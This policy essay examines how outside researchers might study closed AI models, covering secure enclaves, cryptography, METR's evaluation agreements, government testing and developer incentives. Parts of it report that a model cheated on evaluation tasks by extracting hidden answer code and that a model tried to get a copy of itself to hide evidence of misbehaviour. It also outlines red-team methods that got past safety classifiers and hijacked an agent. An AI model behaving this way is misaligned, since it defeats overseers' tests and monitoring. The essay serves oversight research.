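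The testers also had only black-box access. An enclave could in principle run code that reads activations if the developer approved it, but no trial has demonstrated this on a closed model. For now, the deception team could keep its questions secret but couldn't train its probe on the model's activations.

So far, the main customers for this technology have been researchers working with sensitive personal data, not AI developers. OpenMined's *Two Years In* describes two projects under NAIRR. One, at Concordia University Wisconsin, used protected records from several institutions to study how to keep students from dropping out. The other, led from Indiana University, will run a small language model in an enclave to remove identifying details from medical records. Most of the proposals OpenMined receives are about health care. Researchers may also want to study closed models, but that demand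 hasn't come through this route. NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect developers and the owners of test data.

### The 2025 attacks

Researchers showed in autumn 2025 that physical access to a machine can defeat these protections. In three separate attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, they attached cheap equipment to a server's memory. The first two worked only with an older type of memory. TEE.fail worked on the newer type and defeated the latest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The attacker must also control the machine's operating system, which is possible for the machine's owner and some intruders.

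The damage goes beyond reading one machine's memory. The TEE.fail researchers, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, extracted the keys that processors use to sign attestations, SC Media reported. Someone with such a key could forge a report that approved code was running in a sealed enclave when it wasn't. The attack also undermined attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, which depends on the processor beside them. Trask and colleagues accept that the whole scheme fails if a chip's secrets leak, but their claim that a cloud company couldn't recover the data by physically inspecting the memory is too strong after TEE.fail.

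Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to stop attacks requiring physical access, and neither planned a fix, SecurityWeek reported. This is reasonable for most customers. A hospital that rents a server from a large cloud company, for example, mainly worries about hackers and the company's other customers, not about technicians opening the case.

Someone with physical access to secure hardware may be able to break its protections, which is a problem for access to AI models because one of the two sides may own the building. If the enclave is in the developer's data centre, the developer has the physical access needed to reach the team's questions. If it's at the university, a thief there could reach the weights, which are worth far more than the few hours and electronic equipment an attack would take. Both sides would therefore want the machine in a guarded room run by a neutral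 host. Secure hardware then greatly reduces what the host's staff could do without physical access to the machine, but the two sides would still need to choose the host carefully.

Using chips from several manufacturers solves only part of the problem. Schnabl and colleagues point out that if the same audit runs on different kinds of enclave, readers can choose which result to believe, but one broken enclave is enough to leak the weights. Suppose each of two kinds independently has a 5% chance of being broken. There is a 0.25% chance that both are broken, which would let someone forge both results, and a 9.75% chance that at least one is, which could let the weights leak.

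### Cryptography without special chips

Some methods rely on mathematics instead of trust in a manufacturer. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) lists several that hide the inputs to a calculation. Many can in theory handle any calculation, but their slowness limits their use.

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their inputs. The classic example, from 1982, is two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. In one common version, each party splits its numbers into random-looking pieces and distributes them among the parties, who calculate on the pieces and combine their results only at the end. Adding numbers is easy, but multiplying them takes extra messages between the parties, and a model with 8 billion weights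 does roughly 8 billion multiplications for each token. Dividing the work into large batches helps a lot, but the method can still require too much computing and communication to be practical, according to *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on data that stays encrypted. The deception team would encrypt its questions, the developer would run the model on them without decrypting them, and only the team could read the answers. This is slow because each encrypted number is much larger than the original and every operation adds a little noise that the computer has to keep removing.

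Zero-knowledge proofs let the team check that a particular model produced an answer without learning the model's weights, but the developer sees every question. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights, runs the model in the ordinary way and attaches a proof that the fingerprinted weights produced the answer. Schnabl and colleagues describe this method as orders of magnitude slower than their own enclaves, which were about a hundred times slower than a GPU.

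| Method | What it hides | What it proves | What the parties still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave with attestation | Weights and questions, from each other's owners and from the machine's owner | Which code ran | The chip's manufacturer, and whoever can physically reach the machine |
| Multi-party computation | Each party's inputs | Nothing about the model, in basic versions | That the parties holding the pieces don't pool them |
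| Homomorphic encryption | Questions and answers, from the developer | Nothing about the model, in basic versions | That the developer ran the right model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights, from the researcher | That the fingerprinted weights gave the answer | That the developer keeps the questions private |

Enclaves are the only practical choice of the four for a team that wants to study a large model this year. Zero-knowledge proofs could still help with small checks, such as confirming a few disputed answers.

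### Results that give away secrets

An enclave releases only what both sides agreed to, but they may agree to release too much. A simple probe contains one number for each activation in the layer it reads. If the deception team downloaded a probe with 4,096 numbers, it would learn the layer's width, a design detail the developer may want to hide. Receiving only the probe's accuracy would tell the team almost nothing about the model's design, but the team couldn't examine the probe.

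One way to prevent leaks is to strictly limit the size of the result. *Auditor in a box* suggests that a query could return a single yes or no, which is one bit of information. Even 1,000 such answers come to only 125 bytes, so nobody could steal 810 GB of weights this way. Some secrets do fit in one bit, though, such as whether a company uses a particular training technique. One reader replied to the post that a dishonest auditing program could reveal this by falsely accusing the company of an offence if it uses the technique and reporting nothing if it doesn't. The accusation would fail on appeal, but the information would already have leaked.

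### Research that changes as it goes

Auditors can write their tests in advance, but researchers usually can't, because each result changes what they want to try next. In the 2024 trial, people spent about 27 minutes on a single computation, not counting machine time. If the deception team tried 50 versions of its probe and each needed the same approval, staff from both organisations would spend more than 22 hours on calls. On NDIF, a comparable experiment takes seconds and needs no approval. Trask and colleagues also identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, ahead of hardware speed.

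The two sides could approve a set of permitted operations instead of each program. The team could then run any program within that set, as long as each result stayed under a size limit. NDIF's original design worked in a similar way, and OpenMined has suggested using NNsight so that researchers can propose experiments without seeing a model's architecture. The developer would have to consider carefully what the team could learn by combining a series of well-chosen small results. This seems the most promising direction for research on internals, though no one has tried it on a closed model inside an enclave.

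*Auditor in a box* describes a prototype in which an open-weight language model runs inside the enclave and answers agreed questions about private material, so the parties don't need exact code for every question. They still have to agree on the wording of the model's instructions, and the model will sometimes accuse someone wrongly. The post proposes an appeal in which the accused party submits further evidence, also inside the enclave. A dishonest party has a large advantage because it can download the same model and practise misleading it in private.

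None of this covers what happens outside the enclave. A developer that ran its public service in enclaves could still be training a different model that fails the same test. *Auditor in a box* suggests that human auditors return periodically to check that the system still covers what the company does.

### Deciding who gets in

The chip can check software, but it cannot check whether the person who wrote it is a careful scientist, a competitor's employee or a spy. Someone still has to decide whether the deception team may submit code and whether its question is worth the computing time. If both sides must approve every run, the developer also keeps a veto. It can refuse a critic by never uploading the weights, and the enclave provides no way to appeal.

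Secure hardware could make an intermediary institution easier to set up. A clearinghouse that ran its experiments in enclaves would never hold readable weights, so it could spend less on security staff and more on people who understand the research. Its engineers could rebuild the software and check the fingerprints for every project, which a small university team may not know how to do. The team would rely on the engineers' competence and the panel's fairness, but wouldn't have to show its questions to either group.

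## The case for direct access without an intermediary

Opponents can argue that researchers and developers don't need a clearinghouse, a neutral host or a sealed processor between them, because a developer and an outside group can sign an agreement and start work. Apart from the government institutes' tests, the deepest published outside work on closed models was done this way, much of it by METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents.

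### METR's agreements

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since 2023. OpenAI or Anthropic cooperated on 12 of them, and the other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models that anyone can download. METR runs mostly on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models.

For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the finished model and a "railfree" version without the usual restrictions. OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering. METR estimates the length of software task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. This was difficult because Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden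 source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says both sides understood that the review was meant only to check for confidential information, and that METR changed no conclusions because of it. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public facts. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

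Editorial control has varied between agreements. According to METR (2026), Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its Opus 5.5 tests before METR approved the final text. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. The companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, but METR says they had no editorial control over the report.

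In the deepest study so far, METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It reviewed internal performance data, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the pace estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Even so, the estimate relied on internal information that nobody could have obtained by sending prompts to a model.

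Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. These terms gave METR more freedom than OpenAI's had in June.

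METR has also criticised Anthropic without losing access. In May, METR (2026) wrote that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak survey of how staff used the model. Five months later Anthropic gave METR much deeper access, and METR disagreed with the company again. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is one evaluator's experience with a company that advertises its concern for safety, so a less well-known critic might fare worse.

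### Knowledge, speed and leaks

A developer can give evaluators help that a broker couldn't. OpenAI sent METR a guide to setting up Codex, the software in which Sol works as an agent. Such guidance matters because a tester who sets a model up badly will underestimate it. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including cases in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A neutral host with the same weights would have neither the guide nor knowledge of the incidents unless the developer shared them.

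Some important questions are about the company as much as the model. Companies monitor the AI agents that work for them, and METR worries that models may learn to evade that monitoring. METR says ruling this out takes deep access to internal systems, which pre-release testing doesn't provide. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring system, and in October employees of METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*.

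If an evaluator reports a weakness directly to the engineers who run a model, they can start repairing it immediately. Routing the report through an intermediary would delay the repair and reveal the weakness to another organisation. Evaluators can also advise a developer before it finishes its own tests. METR recommended changes to OpenAI's safety experiments on its open-weight gpt-oss models, and later published an account of how OpenAI had followed up.

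Delays at an intermediary would matter most just before a model's release. Anthropic gave METR ten business days to test Opus 5.5, while researchers can wait nearly four months for resources from NAIRR. An intermediary could vet evaluators in advance, but they also need to change their tests as results come in, and waiting for a committee to approve each change would use up the ten days.

Each additional organisation with access must also protect it. METR refers to an unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the people evaluating that model see its answers (METR, 2026). New staff practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews. Attackers still stole a key for public models in March 2026 and used a substantial amount of credit (METR, 2026). In May they searched METR's systems for openings and tried to reach internal data through a connection that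 METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

An intermediary holding keys to several developers' models would be a more valuable target than METR. But without one, every university team with deep access would need similar defences of its own, and few could afford them. The security argument for direct access therefore holds for a handful of well-protected organisations but weakens as the number of researchers grows.

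### Programmes, embedded evaluators and law

Developers can grant direct access through their own programmes and contracts. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program consider applications from outside organisations that do security work. A commenter on the 2026 forum post *Model access for third-parties* named both and could not recall an equivalent for researchers blocked by the limits on AI development work. Contracts with evaluators are more flexible, and their terms vary. METR refuses payment, while Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly.

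Evaluators can also work inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, who could watch a model develop in training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on this work over five years. In October, Anthropic began giving similar access to METR. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

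Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which outlined legislation that would put evaluators inside frontier laboratories. Anthropic says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Access comparable to an employee's may also be partial. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models during the 11-week study.

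Legislators could instead require access. The EU's code of practice already expects developers to give evaluators versions of their models with minimal safeguards, according to another commenter on the forum post. In the United States, the advocacy article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* urges Congress to base a requirement on METR's four-company study. Assessors would regularly examine each company's internal models and safeguards, and the company would have no right to approve the final report.

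A law would stop developers from refusing access, which neither a contract nor a voluntary clearinghouse can do. But it would have to define who counts as an evaluator, and somebody would have to apply that definition. If a regulator applied it, the regulator would be vetting people, which is one of an intermediary's main jobs.

### Auditing and its four levels

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed proposal for direct scrutiny in *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January. They argue that companies can't publish everything the public needs to judge their safety, because some of it is legitimately secret. They therefore propose that independent auditors see the secret material and publish conclusions that others can rely on, as financial auditors do. Brundage works at AVERI, the non-profit that tested Google's Gemini model inside an enclave, and several contributors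 work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research.

Their AI Assurance Levels indicate how much confidence readers can place in an audit.

| Level | What auditors can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| 2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | The near-term goal for the leading developers |
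| 3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | That the company has not deceived them in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

These levels make it harder for a company to present a light test as a thorough one. They also show the limits of direct access so far, since auditors can't yet rule out serious deception by the company they examine. METR's 11-week study had some features of level 2, such as staff interviews and data on the whole company.

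To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, or an AI system could summarise documents that the auditors weren't allowed to see. An audit's findings would expire automatically once the assumptions behind them stopped holding. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait for a period before moving between audit work and industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for lenient auditors. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

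Brundage and colleagues would also create an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees accounting firms. So even the best-developed plan for direct access includes a third party. It would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, but it wouldn't handle the models or schedule the work. This seems sensible for audits, because it adds accountability without making auditors queue each time they need a model, though it does less for researchers who aren't auditors.

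### Who gets chosen and what they may say

An obvious objection to direct access is that developers choose their own examiners. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, and says the company is in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic reasonably says that evaluators should have relevant expertise and shouldn't own shares in the company they examine, but it also decides who meets those conditions.

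As a check on this power, METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other scientists could then form their own views, and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring an overly friendly evaluator. The 11-week study shows the limits of this remedy, because METR described its redactions but readers can't examine most of the evidence that persuaded it.

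Small groups also lack contacts. One participant in the forum discussion recalled that OpenAI once gave outsiders access to the base version of GPT-4, the model before its training as an assistant, and that they could get a key by sending a Slack message. This was easy only for people who already knew whom to message. Another participant replied that non-public models have become harder to get and may now need government approval.

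Participants in the discussion disagreed most sharply over whether evaluators could say what access they had. The exchange began when someone complained that the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model were blocking safety research. Someone asked whether METR and Redwood could get the model without the safeguards. A METR employee replied that, as far as they knew, METR had disclosed its access only for models whose evaluations it had already published. They added that always working under Fable's safeguards would be "pretty bad" for measuring how well a model does AI research.

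The employee said that if a developer denied METR the access it needed, METR could complain publicly at some point, usually in its report on the model. If the model was still secret, METR would probably wait for the release and object privately in the meantime. If the missing access meant that METR couldn't rule out an imminent catastrophe, it would also tell the government. The employee, who develops evaluation methods and doesn't run evaluations, called this a guess and said that it would depend on the agreement with the developer.

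Other participants suggested reasons for staying silent about access. An organisation known to have special access becomes a target for hackers and spies, and developers may face demands from others who want the same. One person found the second reason convincing, because evaluators currently depend on developers' goodwill and should make access as easy to grant as possible. An opponent asked why safety organisations were making the companies' arguments for them, since a company can easily ignore a request. The same critic thought it would clearly be very bad if evaluators had barred themselves from raising the problem. A participant then said that Apollo Research did not have access to Fable with its strictest limits on AI research removed.

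METR's confidentiality policy helps explain its caution. In it, METR warns staff that even confirming they lack access to something gives information away. If METR always said so when it had no special access, its silence at other times would reveal that it did. This is a good reason for secrecy about an unreleased model, and the stolen key shows that the fear of attack is realistic. But the reason is weak once a model is on sale, because silence then leaves the public unable to tell whether an evaluator found no problem or never had the access to look for one.

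### The researchers left out

Direct access works best for an organisation whose question the developer also wants answered, or feels public pressure to answer. It also helps if the organisation has people who can spend weeks inside a company, a reputation that makes it hard to ignore, and money. METR, for example, raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. For such groups, an intermediary might well be an obstacle.

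The university team studying deception has none of these advantages. A developer's own programme would probably give the team prompts and answers. METR's published list of what it received for Sol includes the model's written reasoning but not its activations, so the same agreement would not let the team train its probe. An embedded evaluator might be able to see activations, but its job would be to assess the company's risks.

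Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, an auditor could subcontract work it lacked the expertise to do, so a team with a working deception probe might gain access to the model that way. The auditor would then choose which outsiders could study the model and on what terms, acting as an intermediary but without a public application process or any duty to explain a refusal.

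## Will developers use an intermediary?

A developer of a closed model can already choose evaluators and decide how much they see. Unless the law requires it to use a clearinghouse or a neutral host, it will do so only if that serves it better than its own arrangements. A university team studying deception in the model depends on the developer's decision, because nobody else can supply the model.

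A developer could gain four things from an intermediary. The public is more likely to believe findings from researchers the company didn't pick. Those researchers find faults without charging. One intermediary can vet researchers for several developers, which spreads the cost. A company under independent scrutiny may also face less pressure for regulation. But the company risks leaks, spends staff time supporting the research, and may get unwelcome results or help its rivals, who can read the same papers.

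Let G stand for the total gains and R for the total risks. Let N be the net value of the company's own access programme, meaning that programme's gains minus its risks. The developer joins when

G − R > N and G − R > 0

A company will use an intermediary only if it prefers doing so both to running its existing access programme and to giving no access. The first condition is usually harder to meet, because a company can benefit from an intermediary and still prefer the programme it already runs.

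### A leading and a trailing developer

The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates. The leading developer sells the strongest model on the market, and the trailing one sells a closed model some months behind it.

| Term | Leader, intermediary | Leader, own programme | Trailing, intermediary | Trailing, own programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible findings | 6 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Free testing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
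| Shared vetting | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Less pressure for regulation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaks | −8 | −3 | −3 | −2 |
| Staff time | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Unwelcome results | −3 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Help to rivals | −4 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Net value | −2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

With these numbers, the trailing developer joins, since 5 is more than 1, and the leader stays out. A leak would hurt the leader more, and rivals have more to learn from the leader. The leader also needs an intermediary less, because well-known evaluators will test its models anyway. A less prominent company has trouble attracting testers and persuading customers to trust its own safety claims.

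If real companies resemble these two, an intermediary would mostly get the models that researchers want least. Trailing developers can instead publish their weights, as many Chinese companies do, and researchers can then study the models on NDIF or their own machines. That leaves a fairly narrow group of companies likely to join, those that are behind but want to keep their models closed.

Each arrangement changes different terms.

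| Arrangement | Gains it raises | Risks it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Public hosting of open models | Free research on the model | Hardly any, since the weights are already public |
| Donated access through a public programme | Some shared vetting and goodwill | Hardly any, since the company already sells the product |
| Government institute | Expert testing, less pressure for regulation | Fewer public surprises, because faults usually go to the developer first |
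| Clearinghouse | Credible findings, shared vetting | More unwelcome results, because the developer no longer picks the researchers |
| Neutral host | Credible findings | More risk of theft from a second copy, less staff time after delivery |
| Secure hardware | Credible findings | Less risk of leaks, more staff time for reviewing code |

A neutral host therefore increases the leader's largest risk, while secure hardware reduces it. Suppose that running a host's experiments in enclaves cut the leader's expected loss from leaks from 8 points to 3 and added 1 point of staff time. The intermediary's net value to the leader would rise from −2 to 2, which would make it acceptable, but the leader would still stay out because its own programme is worth 4.

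### What government testers found

The best evidence that developers gain from outside testing comes from the British and American institutes. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* briefly describes its voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI. The details are in accounts that the two companies published on the same day in September 2025.

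OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf. An attacker could have taken remote control of the computers the agent was using in that session and impersonated the customer on websites where they had logged in. CAISI's staff first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because OpenAI's other protections would block an attack. They then combined the flaws with a method for hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

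The UK institute spent the summer of 2025 attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its policies and retraining some of the classifiers that detect dangerous requests. The two teams met about once a week, and the institute tested each fix. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried it.

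Anthropic had a similar experience with its classifiers, which block attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), government testers found they could fool an early version by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the material. They also built an attack that hid harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic redesigned the system instead of fixing only that flaw. Another attack broke forbidden text into harmless-looking pieces.

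Both companies clearly valued the free testing, and they gave testers extensive access and information to get it. Anthropic supplied versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, and shared its classifiers' scores during the tests. OpenAI supplied prototypes of its safeguards and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse, and switched off its system for banning accounts. Anthropic concluded that deeper access had let testers find subtler faults, and encouraged other developers to work with the institutes.

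Both companies chose what to publish and had an interest in showing that cooperation works, although the institute confirms that it received in-depth access. A larger problem is that the results may not carry over to research like the deception study. The testers were looking for holes that the companies wanted to close, and those in a classifier can be closed. If the university team found that a model conceals information from its users, the developer might be unable to fix the problem and would still have to answer for the paper, making free testing less valuable to it and unwelcome results more damaging.

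Developers have also kept signing agreements with these testers. When the American institute made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, NIST said the institute would give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Counting the agreements of May 2026, five large developers have agreed to let a government body test their models, though the 2026 dispute over British access shows how easily such testing can lapse.

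Some developers would also like government testing to replace other demands. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for a single national regime in which the federal government, with a stronger CAISI, leads the testing of the most advanced systems. A company that faces a different law in each state has reason to accept one competent federal tester. It has less reason to accept a body that admits academics with their own questions, unless legislators make that a condition of the national regime.

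### The missing closed models

Developers have been much less willing to give access to researchers outside government. They pledged little model access to NAIRR, and neither NDIF nor the public supercomputers in Britain, the EU and Switzerland offer a closed model for white-box research.

This absence could mean that developers have considered the idea and rejected it, or that nobody has made them a firm offer with a secure site, a contract and a budget. The small pledges to NAIRR are also ambiguous, because a company that wants to give academics free prompts can do so through its own programme and take the credit.

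Even a company that agrees to use a broker may deliver little. Academics set up Social Science One in 2018 to broker access to Facebook data, but it did not receive its main dataset until 2020, and Facebook admitted in 2021 that the data had left out about half of its American users.

### Why all may hold back

Some of the terms in the inequality depend on what other developers do. A company that joins alone exposes its faults while its rivals keep theirs hidden, but if they all join, one bad result stands out less. Rivals can learn from research on the leader's model, and if they join too, the leader can learn from research on theirs. Vetting costs fall only when several developers share them, and legislators are more likely to ease pressure on developers if the whole industry accepts scrutiny.

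Suppose that once the leader's main rivals join, its gain from shared vetting rises from 1 to 2 and its gain from less pressure for regulation rises from 3 to 5. Its loss from unwelcome results falls from 3 to 1, and its loss from helping rivals falls from 4 to 1. These changes add 8 points, so joining is now worth 6 to the leader instead of −2, while its own programme is still worth 4.

If two leading companies both face these numbers, each would join if it were sure of the other, and each stays out if it isn't. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both join and one in which neither does, and the companies can be stuck in the worse one without either being unreasonable. Let p be the chance, in one company's judgement, that its rival will join. Joining is the better bet when

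6p − 2(1 − p) > 4

which means that p must be more than 75%. Few executives would be that confident about a competitor.

Secure hardware helps more when the leader's decision depends on its rival than when the leader decides alone. With the saving described above, joining is worth 2 to the leader if it joins alone and 10 if its rival joins too, and the leader needs to be only 25% confident that its rival will join.

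The problem is harder if a company can enjoy the benefits without joining. Suppose legislators ease off the whole industry once most companies accept an intermediary, and this is worth 3 points to a company that stays out. Staying out is then worth 7, compared with 6 for joining, so the company would stay out even if it were certain that its rivals would join. An agreement to join together would then not last without a penalty for leaving. Outsiders can't tell from companies' public statements which of these situations the companies are in, because a company that hoped to free-ride would also say it was waiting for the others.

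### The EU code of practice

Regulation can change the leading developer's decision about using an intermediary by making its own access programme a less comfortable option. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promises developers that sign it less administrative work and more legal certainty than they would have by proving compliance with the AI Act another way. It lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list.

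The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, requires developers of the most capable models to bring in qualified outside evaluators before release. A developer is exempt if its model is no riskier than an earlier one already judged safe, or if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified.

After release, they must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the strongest version on sale, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to the models' written reasoning where it exists. They must publish their criteria for judging applicants. They may not train on the evaluators' questions without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and in most cases they can't delay publication for more than 30 business days.

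These duties remove some of the advantages of a private programme. A company that has to assess applications, support the evaluators and let them publish already spends much of the staff time, and faces many of the unwelcome results, that an intermediary would bring. Suppose the duties reduce the net value of the leader's own programme from 4 to 0, with 2 points lost to staff time and 2 to unwelcome results. An intermediary that handled the applications would save the company that work. The table shows how this changes the leader's decision.

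| What changes | Joining alone | Joining with rivals | Own programme | Confidence in rivals the leader needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2 | 6 | 4 | Over 75% |
| Secure hardware | 2 | 10 | 4 | Over 25% |
| Duties like those in the EU code | −2 | 6 | 0 | Over 25% |
| Both | 2 | 10 | 0 | None |

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the same duties also made the company's own programme more credible, raising its value from 0 to 2 points, the leader would need over 50% confidence without secure hardware.

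The code doesn't require an intermediary, and each company still sets its own criteria and chooses among the applicants. The university team could apply, but a company could ask for a security record that few universities have. The exception for a company that searches and finds no evaluator is also generous, since the company only has to allow for the extra uncertainty in its own risk assessment. An accredited list of evaluators would make it hard for a company to claim that it found none. The *Position Statement* from interface, a European think tank, recommended accreditation partly so that developers would feel safe sharing commercial secrets with listed evaluators.

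The Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections only since 2 August 2026 (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Hungary has also proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies. If the office accepts minimal outside testing, the duties will cost companies little and the leading company's incentives will hardly change.

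The code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to this chapter. A group that small could plausibly negotiate a shared scheme, especially since the Commission already chairs a taskforce of signatories.

### Purchasing, liability and joint commitments

Large customers, such as a health service or defence ministry, could change the decision without a new law by buying only models that independent researchers had studied through an accredited intermediary. If such contracts were worth 7 points a year to the leader, the value of joining alone would rise from −2 to 5, more than that of running its own programme. The condition would have to name the intermediary, because a company could meet a rule requiring only "independent testing" by hiring its own evaluators. American companies reportedly agreed in December 2026 to hire their own safety auditors, which discourages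 use of an intermediary by making private arrangements look more respectable.

A company may fear that a researcher's paper will be used in a lawsuit to prove it knew about a fault. Legislators could protect a company from liability if it gave independent researchers access and repaired the faults they found within a fixed period. The protection would have to lapse if the company ignored the findings, or companies would be rewarded for collecting warnings without acting on them. The EU code has a limited version of this idea, under which reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

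Joint commitments are the most direct answer to an assurance game. Each company could sign a promise that takes effect only once a set number of named rivals have signed, as many treaties do, so that no company has to go first. A government or the Commission would probably have to organise this, because competitors who agree on terms themselves risk scrutiny under competition law. The promise would also have to be specific, such as a number of research places a year or access to a particular model, because otherwise a company could sign and change nothing.

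### The Paris Call

The latest joint commitment is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron launched at the Élysée Palace on 9 November 2026. According to the text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already picks its own evaluators can therefore keep doing so. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which would make companies' results easier to compare.

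The companies that signed the declaration include Anthropic, Cohere, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), from the day of the meeting, lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. The Dutch government's list from a day later adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but has nine companies because it leaves out Japan's Sakana AI. The lists differ because the declaration stayed open to new endorsements.

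*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the declaration lacked teeth. Google has signed the EU code and let outsiders test a Gemini model with questions Google couldn't see, so not signing in Paris doesn't prove that a company rejects outside testing. But companies could learn little from the Paris Call about whether their main rivals would accept an intermediary. The promise has no minimum number of signatories, and each company can decide for itself what is appropriate.

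### An offer that would settle the matter

A firm offer would give the clearest evidence of whether developers will use an intermediary. A credible host with secure hardware, insurance and several years of funding could ask each leading developer to deposit one retired model, let an independent panel choose the researchers, and give up any veto over their papers. Developers would have the least reason to worry about theft of an old model kept inside a secure enclave. If they still refused, it would most likely be because they want to control who studies their models and what gets published, and further work on security would do little to persuade them.

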